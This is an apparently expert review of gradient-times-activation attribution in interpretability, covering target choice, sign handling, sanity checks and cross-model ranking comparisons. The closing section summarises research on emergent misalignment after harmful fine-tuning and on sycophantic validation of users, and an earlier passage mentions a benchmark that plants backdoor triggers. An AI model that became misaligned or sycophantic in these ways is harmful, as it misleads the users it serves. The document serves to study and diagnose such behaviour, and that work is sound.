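| B, log-probability | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A, probability | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| B, probability | 3.6 | 0.01 | 1.805 |

B ranks above A on the first prompt and below it on the second with either target. When we average over the prompts, A ranks higher if the target is log-probability, but B ranks higher if it is probability, because the second prompt then contributes little to the average.

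The score of 3.6 is too large to be a real change in probability, but the error from linear approximation doesn't cause the reversal. If the log-probability scores are exact, removing A lowers the probability by 0.29 on average and removing B lowers it by 0.44, so B still has the larger effect.

Unlike gradient scores, exact ablation effects on one prompt can change rank by magnitude under an increasing transformation of the output, though their signed order stays the same. For example, at a probability of 0.01, removing a unit that contributes 3 to the log-probability lowers the probability by 0.0095, while removing a unit that contributes −2 raises it by 0.064. The second unit has the smaller effect on log-probability, but its effect on probability is almost seven times as large.

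For the same reason, patching in a harmful unit barely changes a probability that is already near zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that measuring probability can miss such negative components. It also compares probability with logit difference on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, by patching MLP layers at each token. The last token of the subject's name appeared more important with probability. Its relative effect was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference when the altered prompt named a different subject, and 1.74 and 0.77 when the researchers added noise to the subject instead.

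We can calculate the weights exactly for a model that chooses between only two answers. If p is the probability of the correct answer, a log-probability score is 1 − p times the logit-difference score, and a probability score is p(1 − p) times the logit-difference score.

| Probability of the correct answer | Weight with logit difference | Weight with log-probability | Weight with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
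| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Averaging log-probability scores emphasises the prompts the model gets wrong, while averaging probability scores emphasises those where it is undecided. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference seems the better default for studying how a model produces correct answers, because the other two targets give little weight to the prompts on which the model is most confidently right.

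### Logit, logit difference or log-probability

The logit of a token isn't an increasing function of its log-probability, because the log-probability also depends on the other logits. Changing from one to the other can therefore alter the ranking even on a single prompt. If s_k is a unit's score for the logit of token k, and p_k is that token's probability, differentiating the softmax gives

log-probability score for token c = s_c − (sum over all k of p_k · s_k)

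A unit that raises all the logits by the same amount has the same s_k for every token, so its log-probability and logit-difference scores are zero, but its logit score can be arbitrarily large.

The next table assumes three possible tokens: the correct answer with probability 0.6, a wrong answer with probability 0.3, and another token with probability 0.1.

| What the unit does | Logit | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability |
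|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all three logits by 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises the correct answer by 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Lowers the wrong answer by 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Raises both answers by 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

The unit that raises all the logits ranks first when the target is a logit, and last or tied for last with the other three targets. Since it can't affect which token the model chooses, its high logit score is misleading for most purposes.

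The unit that raises both answers might recognise that a name should come next. In the task with John and Mary, Nanda uses the logit difference partly to cancel the effect of such units. The logit difference also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because the log-softmax subtracts the same quantity from both logits. But it can't distinguish a unit that promotes the correct answer from one that suppresses the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda say this can cause false positives, but still consider the logit difference a good target overall.

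Raw logits have an advantage over probabilities for finding units that demote an answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that such effects can disappear after the softmax when the answer's probability is already close to zero. The paper also reports probabilities, which reflect competition from the rest of the vocabulary.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an attack that adds the same quantity t to every logit of an image classifier, where t depends strongly on the activations in one corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities stay the same on every image. Grad-CAM maps computed from logits become badly distorted, while those computed from probabilities don't change.

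This counts as a failure if the network's output is taken to be the probabilities, because the alteration leaves them unchanged and so shouldn't change the map. If the output is taken to be the logits, the altered network computes a different function, and the map may change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for probabilities because the usual training loss depends on them. Training then places no constraint on a quantity added to all the logits, so a single logit can include a component that training did not shape. This is a good argument against using single logits, but it doesn't count against using the difference between two logits, since the added quantity cancels.

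The same work tried log-probabilities and, with few exceptions, found no noticeable difference from probabilities. This is expected for Grad-CAM on a single image because, by the chain rule, the two maps differ only by a factor of the probability p.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the general relationship between probability maps and logit maps for Grad-CAM. Before the final ReLU, the probability map for class c equals p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (M_c − M_k), where p_k is the probability of class k and M_k is its logit map. The probability map compares the class with its competitors, giving more weight to the more probable ones. If only one competitor has much probability, the map is close to a rescaled logit-difference map.

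### Signed, absolute and positive-only scores

A signed score gives the direction of a unit's effect. The small network's hidden scores of 6, −3 and 0 indicate that h1 raises the output and h2 lowers it.

Absolute values are useful for finding the units that affect the output most in either direction, for example when choosing units to patch. h2 ranks second by absolute value but last by signed value.

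Positive-only scores replace every negative score with zero. They identify what supports the target, as in Grad-CAM's heat maps, but they give h2 and h3 the same score, so they don't distinguish a unit that opposes the output from one with no effect.

Some evaluations also count only positive attribution. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, describes a test that joins images of different classes into a grid and selects one class as the target. The localisation score is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the image of that class. If the positive scores on the target image total 4, the negative scores there total −4, and the positive scores on the other images total 1, the localisation score is 4/5, or 80%, even though the scores on the target image sum to zero.

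*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a trigger in a network so that researchers know which pixels should score highly. Gradient-based methods consistently needed absolute values to do well. Taking absolute values makes sense for locating a trigger, whose pixels may have scores of either sign, but this result is no reason to discard signs when studying what a unit does.

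### Averaging before or after removing the sign

When a researcher averages scores over several prompts, the result depends on whether they take the absolute value before or after averaging. The table shows the scores of three units on two prompts.

| Unit | Scores | Mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4, −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
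| F | −2, −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Each method ranks a different unit first. E, which raises the target on both prompts, has the highest mean. F has the largest consistent effect, so it ranks first by the absolute value of the mean. D has the largest typical effect on individual prompts, so it ranks first by the mean of absolute values. The absolute value of the mean never exceeds the mean of absolute values, and the two are equal only when no two scores have opposite signs.

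Pruning methods take absolute values before averaging because a unit like D matters on every prompt, and removing it would do harm on some of them. But cancellation is useful when the researcher wants to remove an unwanted effect. In Nanda's example, a fixed bias in GPT-2 Small raises the logit for John by about 1 relative to Mary, compared with a total logit difference of about 3. Nanda therefore also includes a copy of each prompt with the names swapped. If the target is always the correct name minus the wrong one, the bias contributes −1 when the answer is Mary and 1 when it is John, so its mean is zero, whereas the mean of the absolute values would be 1.

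The average depends just as much on how the target is defined. If the researcher used Mary minus John on every prompt, the bias would contribute −1 each time and average to −1. A head that adds 2 to whichever answer is correct would contribute 2 on some prompts and −2 on others, and these would cancel in the average.

The same choice arises within a single prompt when a researcher combines scores across tokens or vector entries. Adding absolute values across entries has the further problem that the result depends on the coordinates. Rotating h1 and h2 changed their scores from (6, −3) to (3, 0), which kept the signed sum at 3 but lowered the sum of absolute values from 9 to 3.

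In this example, rotating the basis can give the sum of absolute products any value from 3 to √18 · √5 ≈ 9.49. The lower bound is the absolute value of the signed sum. The upper bound is the length of the activation vector times the length of the gradient, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a head or a residual-stream vector, it is therefore safer to add the signed products first and then take the absolute value of the total.

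### The randomisation test and its critics

The best-known evidence on the effect of absolute values comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, working down from the top layer, and compared each new attribution map with the original. A method that explains what the network has learned should give a very different map once the learned weights are gone.

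For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. The rank correlation between the absolute maps remained high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. The signs changed again, but the shape of the input remained visible. They concluded that visual inspection can be misleading. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed their tests, but guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients at each ReLU, failed.

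The attribution maps of the trained and randomised networks share an outline because both are multiplied by the same image. Randomising the weights disrupts the signs of the attributions, but taking absolute values hides this. Attributions to hidden units have the same problem when a researcher randomises only the layers above them, because the units' activations stay the same.

Sundararajan and Taly, who had both helped develop integrated gradients, had already raised this objection in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier workshop version of the paper. They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black and therefore score zero with any network. Even two random positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are set to zero in the same places.

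When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute scores dropped to about 0.4. Multiplying the images by unrelated random vectors gave a correlation of 0.424, so the shared input explains nearly all of what remained. With signed scores, the correlation dropped to 0.0. They stressed that these results show only that the test hadn't shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy.

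Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task can make a method fail the test. If a digit is the only object in an image, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and accurate maps for the two would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which accurate maps for the two networks should differ, such as classifying a pair of photographs by only one of them. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the two networks. They still held that an explanation must depend on the model, but suspected that the test was too weak to choose between methods.

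Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test also gives good scores to noise. They proved that uncorrelated maps get close to the best possible result on a common measure of image similarity, even if they contain no information. Randomising the top layers also leaves the large activations below them in place, and these continue to influence the output. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising some layers were clearly correlated, so an accurate map should have stayed partly the same.

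In a separate test that covered parts of the image, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradient × input, reversing the order from the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't use randomisation to rank methods. I find this persuasive, since a method that returned random numbers would pass the randomisation test.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revisions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of an image before the comparison, so that noise in the maps raises a method's score less. With this change, gradient-based methods did worse and the gap between methods narrowed slightly.

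The other revision randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the scores rises. Entropy here measures how evenly the values spread over the bins of a histogram. This keeps the signs and avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. But a histogram ignores position, so the entropy would not change if all the values moved to different pixels. No method was consistently best across the networks and data sets.

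Researchers still use the original test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the signed rank correlation as one of its measures and treats randomisation as a complementary diagnostic, citing its known shortcomings.

### What to state alongside the scores

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, which they describe as a proposal and not an agreed standard. It covers the output, the features, the baseline and any clipping or normalisation, as well as random seeds and the results of sanity checks. Their survey concerns input features and leaves out circuits inside networks. For the scores discussed here, another researcher would need to know:

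- the exact model, the units, and whether their activations come from before or after the nonlinear function
- the target, including the tokens in a logit difference and whether their order changes with the correct answer
- the baseline, the run that supplies the gradient, and any changes to the backward pass
- whether a positive score means that the unit raises the target or that removing it does
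- the order of summing, averaging, normalising, clipping and taking absolute values, and what each step combines
- the prompts, any selection among them, and the random seeds for anything sampled

For the small network, two sentences can report these choices: "We scored the hidden neurons after their ReLUs on the input (2, 1), using y as the target, gradients from an ordinary backward pass on that run, and the activations on (1, 2) as the baseline. A positive score means that a neuron's current value raises y relative to its baseline value, and we ranked the neurons by absolute score without averaging or normalising." Together with the weights, these sentences are enough to reproduce the scores of 0, −3 and −4 and the order h3, h2, h1.

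## Comparing rankings between models

On the input (2, 1), the small network's hidden scores are 6, −3 and 0, so the order by magnitude is h1, h2, h3. On (1, 2), with the same network and zero baseline, the scores are 6, 0 and 4, so the order is h1, h3, h2. A researcher who scored one model on the first input and another on the second could mistake this difference between inputs for a difference between models.

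A comparison between models therefore needs the same inputs and the same target tokens. Suppose the target is defined as the logit of the model's own answer minus the logit of the alternative, and fine-tuning changes the answer from Mary to John. The definition is the same, but a positive score now means support for John.

Models being compared should use the same rule for choosing a baseline, rather than the same baseline value. With a mean baseline, each model needs its own mean, computed over the same prompts, because one model's mean activation may be an extreme value in the other.

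Finally, the researcher has to decide which unit in the second model corresponds to each unit in the first. Comparisons within a single model don't require this step.

### Which unit corresponds to which

Rankings of inputs are the easiest to compare, because two models can receive the same pixels or text. If two language models split a word into different tokens, a researcher can add up the signed token scores within each word and compare words instead. Averaging scores over many images is harder, because a given position has to mean the same thing in all of them.

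*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three classifiers over the same image regions. The model under test had learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. A second model learned the same task from more balanced photographs, and a third learned to predict gender. For each model, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM maps over blocks of the image, ranked the blocks within each image, and took each block's median rank over the test set.

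They then measured the partial correlation between the tested model's and the gender model's rankings of the blocks, controlling for the balanced model's ranking. It was 0.85–0.97 for hair colour and 0.76–0.92 for a similar test on chest X-rays. As the researchers added counterexamples to the training data, the correlation fell below zero for hair colour and towards zero for the X-rays.

This study compares models using Grad-CAM, a close relative of the gradient-times-activation score. Its significance test is less convincing because it shuffles the blocks as if they were independent. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so neighbouring blocks have similar scores, and the test underestimates how often agreement arises by chance. The fall in correlation as the training data became more balanced is better evidence, since the layout of the blocks stayed the same.

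When one model was fine-tuned from the other, their hidden units can be matched by index, because each head or neuron keeps its index during fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses EAP-IG, the path-averaged form of edge attribution patching, to study circuits over the course of fine-tuning. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) applies EAP-IG to the post-training of reasoning models.

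A unit's role can change during fine-tuning even though its index stays the same. Suppose fine-tuning changes h2's outgoing weight from −1 to 1 in the small network. On (2, 1), its score changes from −3 to 3, but its activation and the magnitude of its score both remain 3. The fine-tuning study takes the absolute value of each edge score, so its scores can't show such a change either. The target in *Thinking Sparks!* is typically a KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities move but not whether they move towards the right answer.

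Patching between two checkpoints is a more direct test of whether they still use a layer in the same way. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) takes residual-stream states from the early layers of one checkpoint, computed on an arithmetic problem with the opposite carry, and inserts them into the later layers of another. A control transfers states from the same problem to measure the disruption caused by crossing checkpoints alone. In this exploratory test on 15 pairs of problems, the effect of patching within each checkpoint differed by only −0.022 and −0.054 nats of log-probability at the two layers compared, with intervals that included zero. The experiment used exact patching rather than a gradient score.

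Separately trained networks don't inherit a common neuron order, and training can produce any order because reordering neurons leaves the function unchanged. If a second training run produced the small network with its neurons in the order h3, h1, h2, its scores would be 0, 6 and −3. Comparing these position by position with the original scores of 6, −3 and 0 gives a rank correlation of −0.5, even though the networks differ only in neuron order.

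Researchers can instead pair neurons whose activations correlate most strongly over many inputs. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the pairing, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. But h1 equals 3 on both of the small network's inputs, so its correlation with any other neuron is undefined on those inputs. If the second network contains two copies of h1, a one-to-one pairing leaves one copy unpaired, so a score of 6 is compared with a score of 3. When two paired neurons have very different scores, the scores alone can't show whether the neuron's role changed or the pairing was wrong.

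A crosscoder avoids pairing by learning one dictionary of latents for both models. Its encoder combines the activation vectors from models A and B into a single value z for each latent, and its decoder has a separate direction for that latent in each model. With a zero baseline, the latent's scores are

score in A = z · (g_A · d_A)

score in B = z · (g_B · d_B)

Because z is the same in both, any difference between the scores comes from the gradients and the decoder directions. A latent that only A uses still has a positive z in the calculation for B, but its decoder direction in B should be close to zero.

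*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trained crosscoders on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its base model, then used attribution patching to pick out latents that strongly affect the word "wait" and checked them by steering. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints from pretraining, estimated each latent's effect with integrated gradients in ten steps, and set every average effect below 0.1 to zero. A fixed cut-off like this keeps more latents in whichever checkpoint has larger scores overall, even if the latents rank in the same order in every checkpoint.

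### When one model is more confident

Raw scores can differ in size between models only because one model is more confident. Suppose models A and B choose between the same two answers and give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99. Their logit differences are 2.2 and 4.6. If a head supplies half of the logit difference in each model, it scores 1.1 in A and 2.3 in B. With log-probability as the target, each score is multiplied by 1 − p, which gives 0.11 in A and 0.023 in B. The head's score is about twice as high in B when the target is the logit difference, and about five times as high in A when the target is log-probability, although its share of the logit difference is the same in both models.

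Dividing all of a model's scores by the same positive number removes such differences in scale and keeps the scores in the same order. Other adjustments may change that order.

| Adjustment to one model's scores | Signed order | Magnitude order |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum of the absolute scores, the L2 norm or the largest absolute score | Same | Same |
| Divide by the signed total | Reversed if the total is negative | Same |
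| Subtract the mean, then divide by the standard deviation | Same | Can change |
| Divide each layer's scores by that layer's norm | Can change between layers | Can change between layers |

Subtracting the mean can change how units rank by magnitude. For example, subtracting the mean of 0.92 from the scores 6, −3, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 5.08, −3.92, 0.08, −0.42 and −0.82, which moves the last unit from fifth to third. Dividing by the signed total can also make the scores enormous and unstable, because the total can be close to zero, as it is for the final residual stream in a transformer that normalises just before the unembedding.

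Normalising matters most when a researcher averages scores over prompts before ranking, because it changes how much weight each prompt gets. Achara and colleagues divide each map by the sum of its values, but they then rank the blocks within each image, so the division doesn't affect their results.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings of N units. If d is the difference between a unit's two ranks and no units are tied, then

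Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (N · (N² − 1))

It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked units that two lists have in common. Two random rankings of N units have an average overlap of k/N, so the chance level for the top five of GPT-2's 144 heads is 3.5%. Studies of circuits often report the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared units by the number that appear in at least one list. For lists of equal length, a 50% overlap corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.33.

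Zhang and Wang used top-k overlap to compare scoring methods with exact patching in the same model. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 70.1% of the true top five heads. If two models had the same true top five, and each model's scores found each of those heads independently at that rate, only about half of the five would appear in both lists, so errors in the estimates can look like differences between models.

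Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the list without choosing one value of k. If A(k) is the top-k overlap, then

RBO = (1 − q) · (A(1) + q · A(2) + q² · A(3) + …)

The persistence q lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the first few ranks. With q = 0.5, half the weight goes to whether the two lists rank the same unit first. For lists of finite length, a common convention gives the remaining weight to the overlap at the end of the list.

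Sign agreement is the share of units whose scores have the same sign in both models. Its chance level can be high. If 80% of the scores are positive in one model and all are positive in the other, any pairing of the units gives 80% agreement.

Suppose five heads score 6, −3, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 before fine-tuning and 5, 4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 afterwards. The second head used to lower the target by 3 and now raises it by 4. In the signed ranking it moves from last place to second, and the third, fourth and fifth heads each drop one place. The squared rank differences sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. Ranking by magnitude gives the same order in both models, so the correlation is 1.

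| Measure | Signed scores | Magnitude scores | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| RBO with q = 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The magnitude ranking shows that the same heads matter in both models, and the signed ranking shows that something about them has changed, but neither shows what. Sign agreement is 80% over all five heads, which is exactly the chance level, and 50% over the two heads that both magnitude rankings put at the top. Listing the signs of those two heads shows that the second is the one whose sign differs. A magnitude ranking together with the signs of the top units is therefore more informative here than any of the single numbers.

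Agreement at the top can also differ from agreement over the whole list. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) compared ways of ranking the variables that a transformer used to predict age from blood and clinical measurements. The rankings agreed on some of the highest-ranked variables but only weakly overall. Rankings also differed between trained and randomly initialised models. The paper's main method, attention rollout, multiplies attention matrices and is not a gradient-times-activation score. Still, the comparison illustrates why a correlation over thousands of units can be misleading, because it may depend mostly on the order of units that hardly matter.

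### A ceiling for agreement

A Spearman correlation of 0.6 between two models' rankings means little until we know how well repeated measurements of each model's ranking agree. This agreement is called the noise ceiling.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a component's importance in GPT-2 Small varied from one input to another, even when measured with exact interventions. Averaging over a limited number of prompts leaves some of this variation in the scores as noise. A small fluctuation can then change which components pass a cut-off, producing a different circuit.

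*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) measured stability by resampling the prompts, rerunning EAP-IG and calculating the Jaccard index for each pair of circuits. Circuits from a modified method, CEAP, were at least as stable. The researchers analysed each sentence template separately because different templates activated different circuits. Resampled sets should therefore contain the same mix of templates, or the ceiling on agreement between models will be too low.

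One way to estimate the ceiling is to split the prompts into two halves and score both models on each half. Suppose the correlation between halves is 0.8 for model A and 0.7 for model B. If the models had the same underlying ranking, we would expect A's scores on one half to correlate with B's scores on the other at about √(0.8 · 0.7) = 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.73 would be little evidence that the rankings differ, while 0.4 would be strong evidence if the estimates were precise. The formula assumes independent noise and applies only approximately to rank correlations.

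Each model's ranking is best computed on a different half of the prompts, because an unusual prompt given to both models can shift both rankings in the same direction and make the models look more alike than they are.

Resampling prompts is enough to support a claim about two particular models, but a claim about the general effects of fine-tuning requires several copies fine-tuned with different random seeds. Two such copies may differ from each other as much as either differs from the original.

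### How much circuits vary within one model

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives a rough idea of how high or low such ceilings can be. It covers six tasks and five models, but it compares prompts, tasks and scoring methods within each model and doesn't match units between models. Its two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, are variants of plain gradient-times-activation.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers kept the top 10% of units. They then collected the units that appeared in at least half of these lists and measured how much of a typical prompt's list this common set covered. For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the median coverage was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For individual neurons, it was only 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively. A neuron ranking from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the ranking for another, even within the same model.

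Two models could agree on which components matter because the same general-purpose blocks rank highly for every task. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 at the level of heads and MLP blocks. On average, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks, though these make up only about 4% of the model's components. Comparing rankings for unrelated tasks as well would reveal this kind of agreement.

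Neuron circuits were much more task-specific. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons. With RelP, the difference was 26.8 points. Neurons are therefore better suited to finding what is particular to a task, but a stable ranking takes many prompts.

The scoring method affected the rankings more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same components on the same prompt had an average Spearman correlation of 0.36, and the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23. Comparing a published EAP-IG circuit for one model with a RelP circuit for another would probably measure the difference between methods.

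The study also followed OLMo-2-1B through pretraining and found that the reuse of components across prompts was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. This comparison uses a summary of each checkpoint's ranking instead of the ranking itself, so it does not require matching units between checkpoints.

Correlations between tasks can also help interpret correlations between models. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranked more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed only in the number of digits. Grouping the problems whose rankings had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five groups, such as sums of two equally long numbers and sums with a longer first number. Sun compares subtasks within one model and defines an edge's importance as the effect of ablating it.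 Still, if changing the number of digits can bring the correlation below 0.6, a correlation of 0.6 between two models need not mean that they work differently.

### Features that do not recur

Sparse autoencoders add a source of variation, because training one twice on the same model can give different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the highest-ranking latents are often the least reproducible.

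Their main measure, top-50 sharing, counts how many of the 50 most important latents in one SAE have a match anywhere in a second SAE, not just in its top 50. Two latents match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Both SAEs come from the same language model and differ only in their training seed, so the measure compares training runs, not language models. It tests whether a latent exists in both dictionaries, not whether it has the same rank in each. Its chance level is therefore the sharing rate for the whole dictionary instead of k/N.

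The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens. They make most of the variation in the activations lie along a single direction. An SAE can represent that direction with one latent or with several latents whose components in other directions cancel.

Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation vector is (10, 0). One SAE might use a single latent along (1, 0) with a value of 10. Another might use two latents, along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with a value of 10. Both reconstruct the vector exactly. If the gradient is (0.1, 1), the single latent scores 1, while the two latents score 9.2 and −8.2. Their total is also 1, but by absolute value each would rank far above the single latent. A third SAE could split the vector along different directions, so these high-ranking latents might not appear in it.

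Delisle and Tan ranked latents mainly by the increase in loss when they set one latent to zero. They repeated the test with gradient times activation, summing the absolute products over tokens. They also trained SAEs on activations from which they had removed the dominant direction, and added that direction back to the SAE's output. The table gives the percentages of latents shared.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 by ablation | Top 50 by gradient × activation | The same, with the dominant direction removed |
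|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 89.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 94.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 93.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 45.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 16.0 | 46.5 |

In the first four models, both rankings select latents that mostly don't recur, and removing the dominant direction largely fixes this. In the Gemma models, the ablation ranking was already reproducible but the gradient ranking was not, so a reproducible ablation ranking doesn't guarantee a reproducible gradient ranking. Part of the difference may come from taking absolute values at each token, which gives high scores to latents whose effects cancel over the text.

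Resampling the articles used for ranking hardly changed these ablation results. In GPT-2, both ends of the 95% interval for top-50 sharing were 5.5%. Prompt resampling alone would have made the measurement look very precise, but almost none of the top latents recurred in a second training run.

A simpler remedy for existing SAEs is to leave out latents whose directions have a squared cosine similarity of 0.01 or more with the dominant direction. This removed only 0.7–3.9% of latents. The 50 most important remaining latents, ranked by ablation, had sharing rates of 77.5–96%.

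Crosscoders have the same weakness. On four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3–4% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised this to 83–93%. The crosscoders in the study of "wait" may be less affected, because they were trained with a penalty on the size of latent values. In Delisle and Tan's tests, ReLU SAEs with such a penalty shared at least 95% of their top 50 latents across seeds in every model. Researchers who compare models through a shared dictionary should still train the dictionary a second time.

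### The same text before and after fine-tuning

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared rankings between models more directly. They fine-tuned three language models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave the original and fine-tuned versions of each model the same questions and supporting passages. Each question came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning collection and three from texts not used in fine-tuning. Four attribution methods ranked the passages. These methods relied on removing or masking passages, or on values based on the model's hidden states, and none used the gradient-times-activation score.

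The agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning, measured by RBO with q = 0.5, was 0.34–0.56, which Trinh and colleagues describe as low. If each ranking contains six passages, two random orders have an average RBO of about 0.33, so the lowest values are barely better than chance. Some of the methods sample random combinations of passages, so part of the disagreement could be noise. Running each method twice on the same model would show how much.

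The scores also fell after fine-tuning for three of the four methods. This makes sense for methods that measure the effect of removal, because removing a passage that states a fact does less harm once the model has learned that fact. Gradient times activation would probably show a similar fall, since it also estimates the effect of removal.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should keep its ranking after fine-tuning, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find evidence for a reader to check. But if the purpose is to find what the model depends on, a lower score is the right result, and the change in ranking is a finding about the model rather than a failure of the method.

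### Attribution within one model or activations between two

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, studies two kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models. Earlier work there compared a model before and after fine-tuning, selected the sparse-autoencoder (SAE) latents whose activations differed most, and tested them by steering, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction while the model runs. The new method scores latents using only the misbehaving model.

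Let L be the loss on a completion, a_t the activation vector at prompt token t, g_t the gradient of L with respect to it, and ā the average activation vector over a large set of prompts. The score of latent i, with decoder direction d_i, is

δ = −(g_t · d_i) · ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

This is the projection score with a mean baseline and its sign reversed. It estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation's projection onto d_i were set to its average, so a positive score means the direction makes the completion more likely. The researchers averaged δ over the tokens of the prompt. They then took pairs of completions to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and subtracted the second score from the first. They averaged these differences over many pairs and called the result Δ-attribution.

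Because the prompt comes before either completion, its activations are the same for both. Only the gradients differ. If g_t and g′_t are the gradients for the unwanted and the acceptable completion, the difference at each token is

Δ-attribution = −((g_t − g′_t) · d_i) · ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

For example, if the projection is 2 above its average and the two gradients along d_i are −0.3 and 0.1, the scores are 0.6 and −0.2, and their difference is 0.8. Scoring the latent once with the difference in loss as the target gives the same result, so anything that supports both completions equally cancels, as it does in a logit difference.

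In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate health information, which made it misaligned more broadly. They sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from it and selected the 100 latents with the largest Δ-attribution. In the second experiment, they studied a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 148 pairs and again selected 100 latents.

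To test the latents, they steered the misbehaving model away from each one and steered a separate, well-behaved model towards it. GPT-5 graded the new completions. For comparison, they tested the 100 latents with the largest Δ-activation, the difference in activation between the misbehaving and well-behaved models. In both experiments and both steering directions, the Δ-attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour than the Δ-activation list did, and the average change was larger.

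The same latent, associated with provocative and extreme language, had the highest Δ-attribution in both experiments. Steering towards it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increases of any tested latent.

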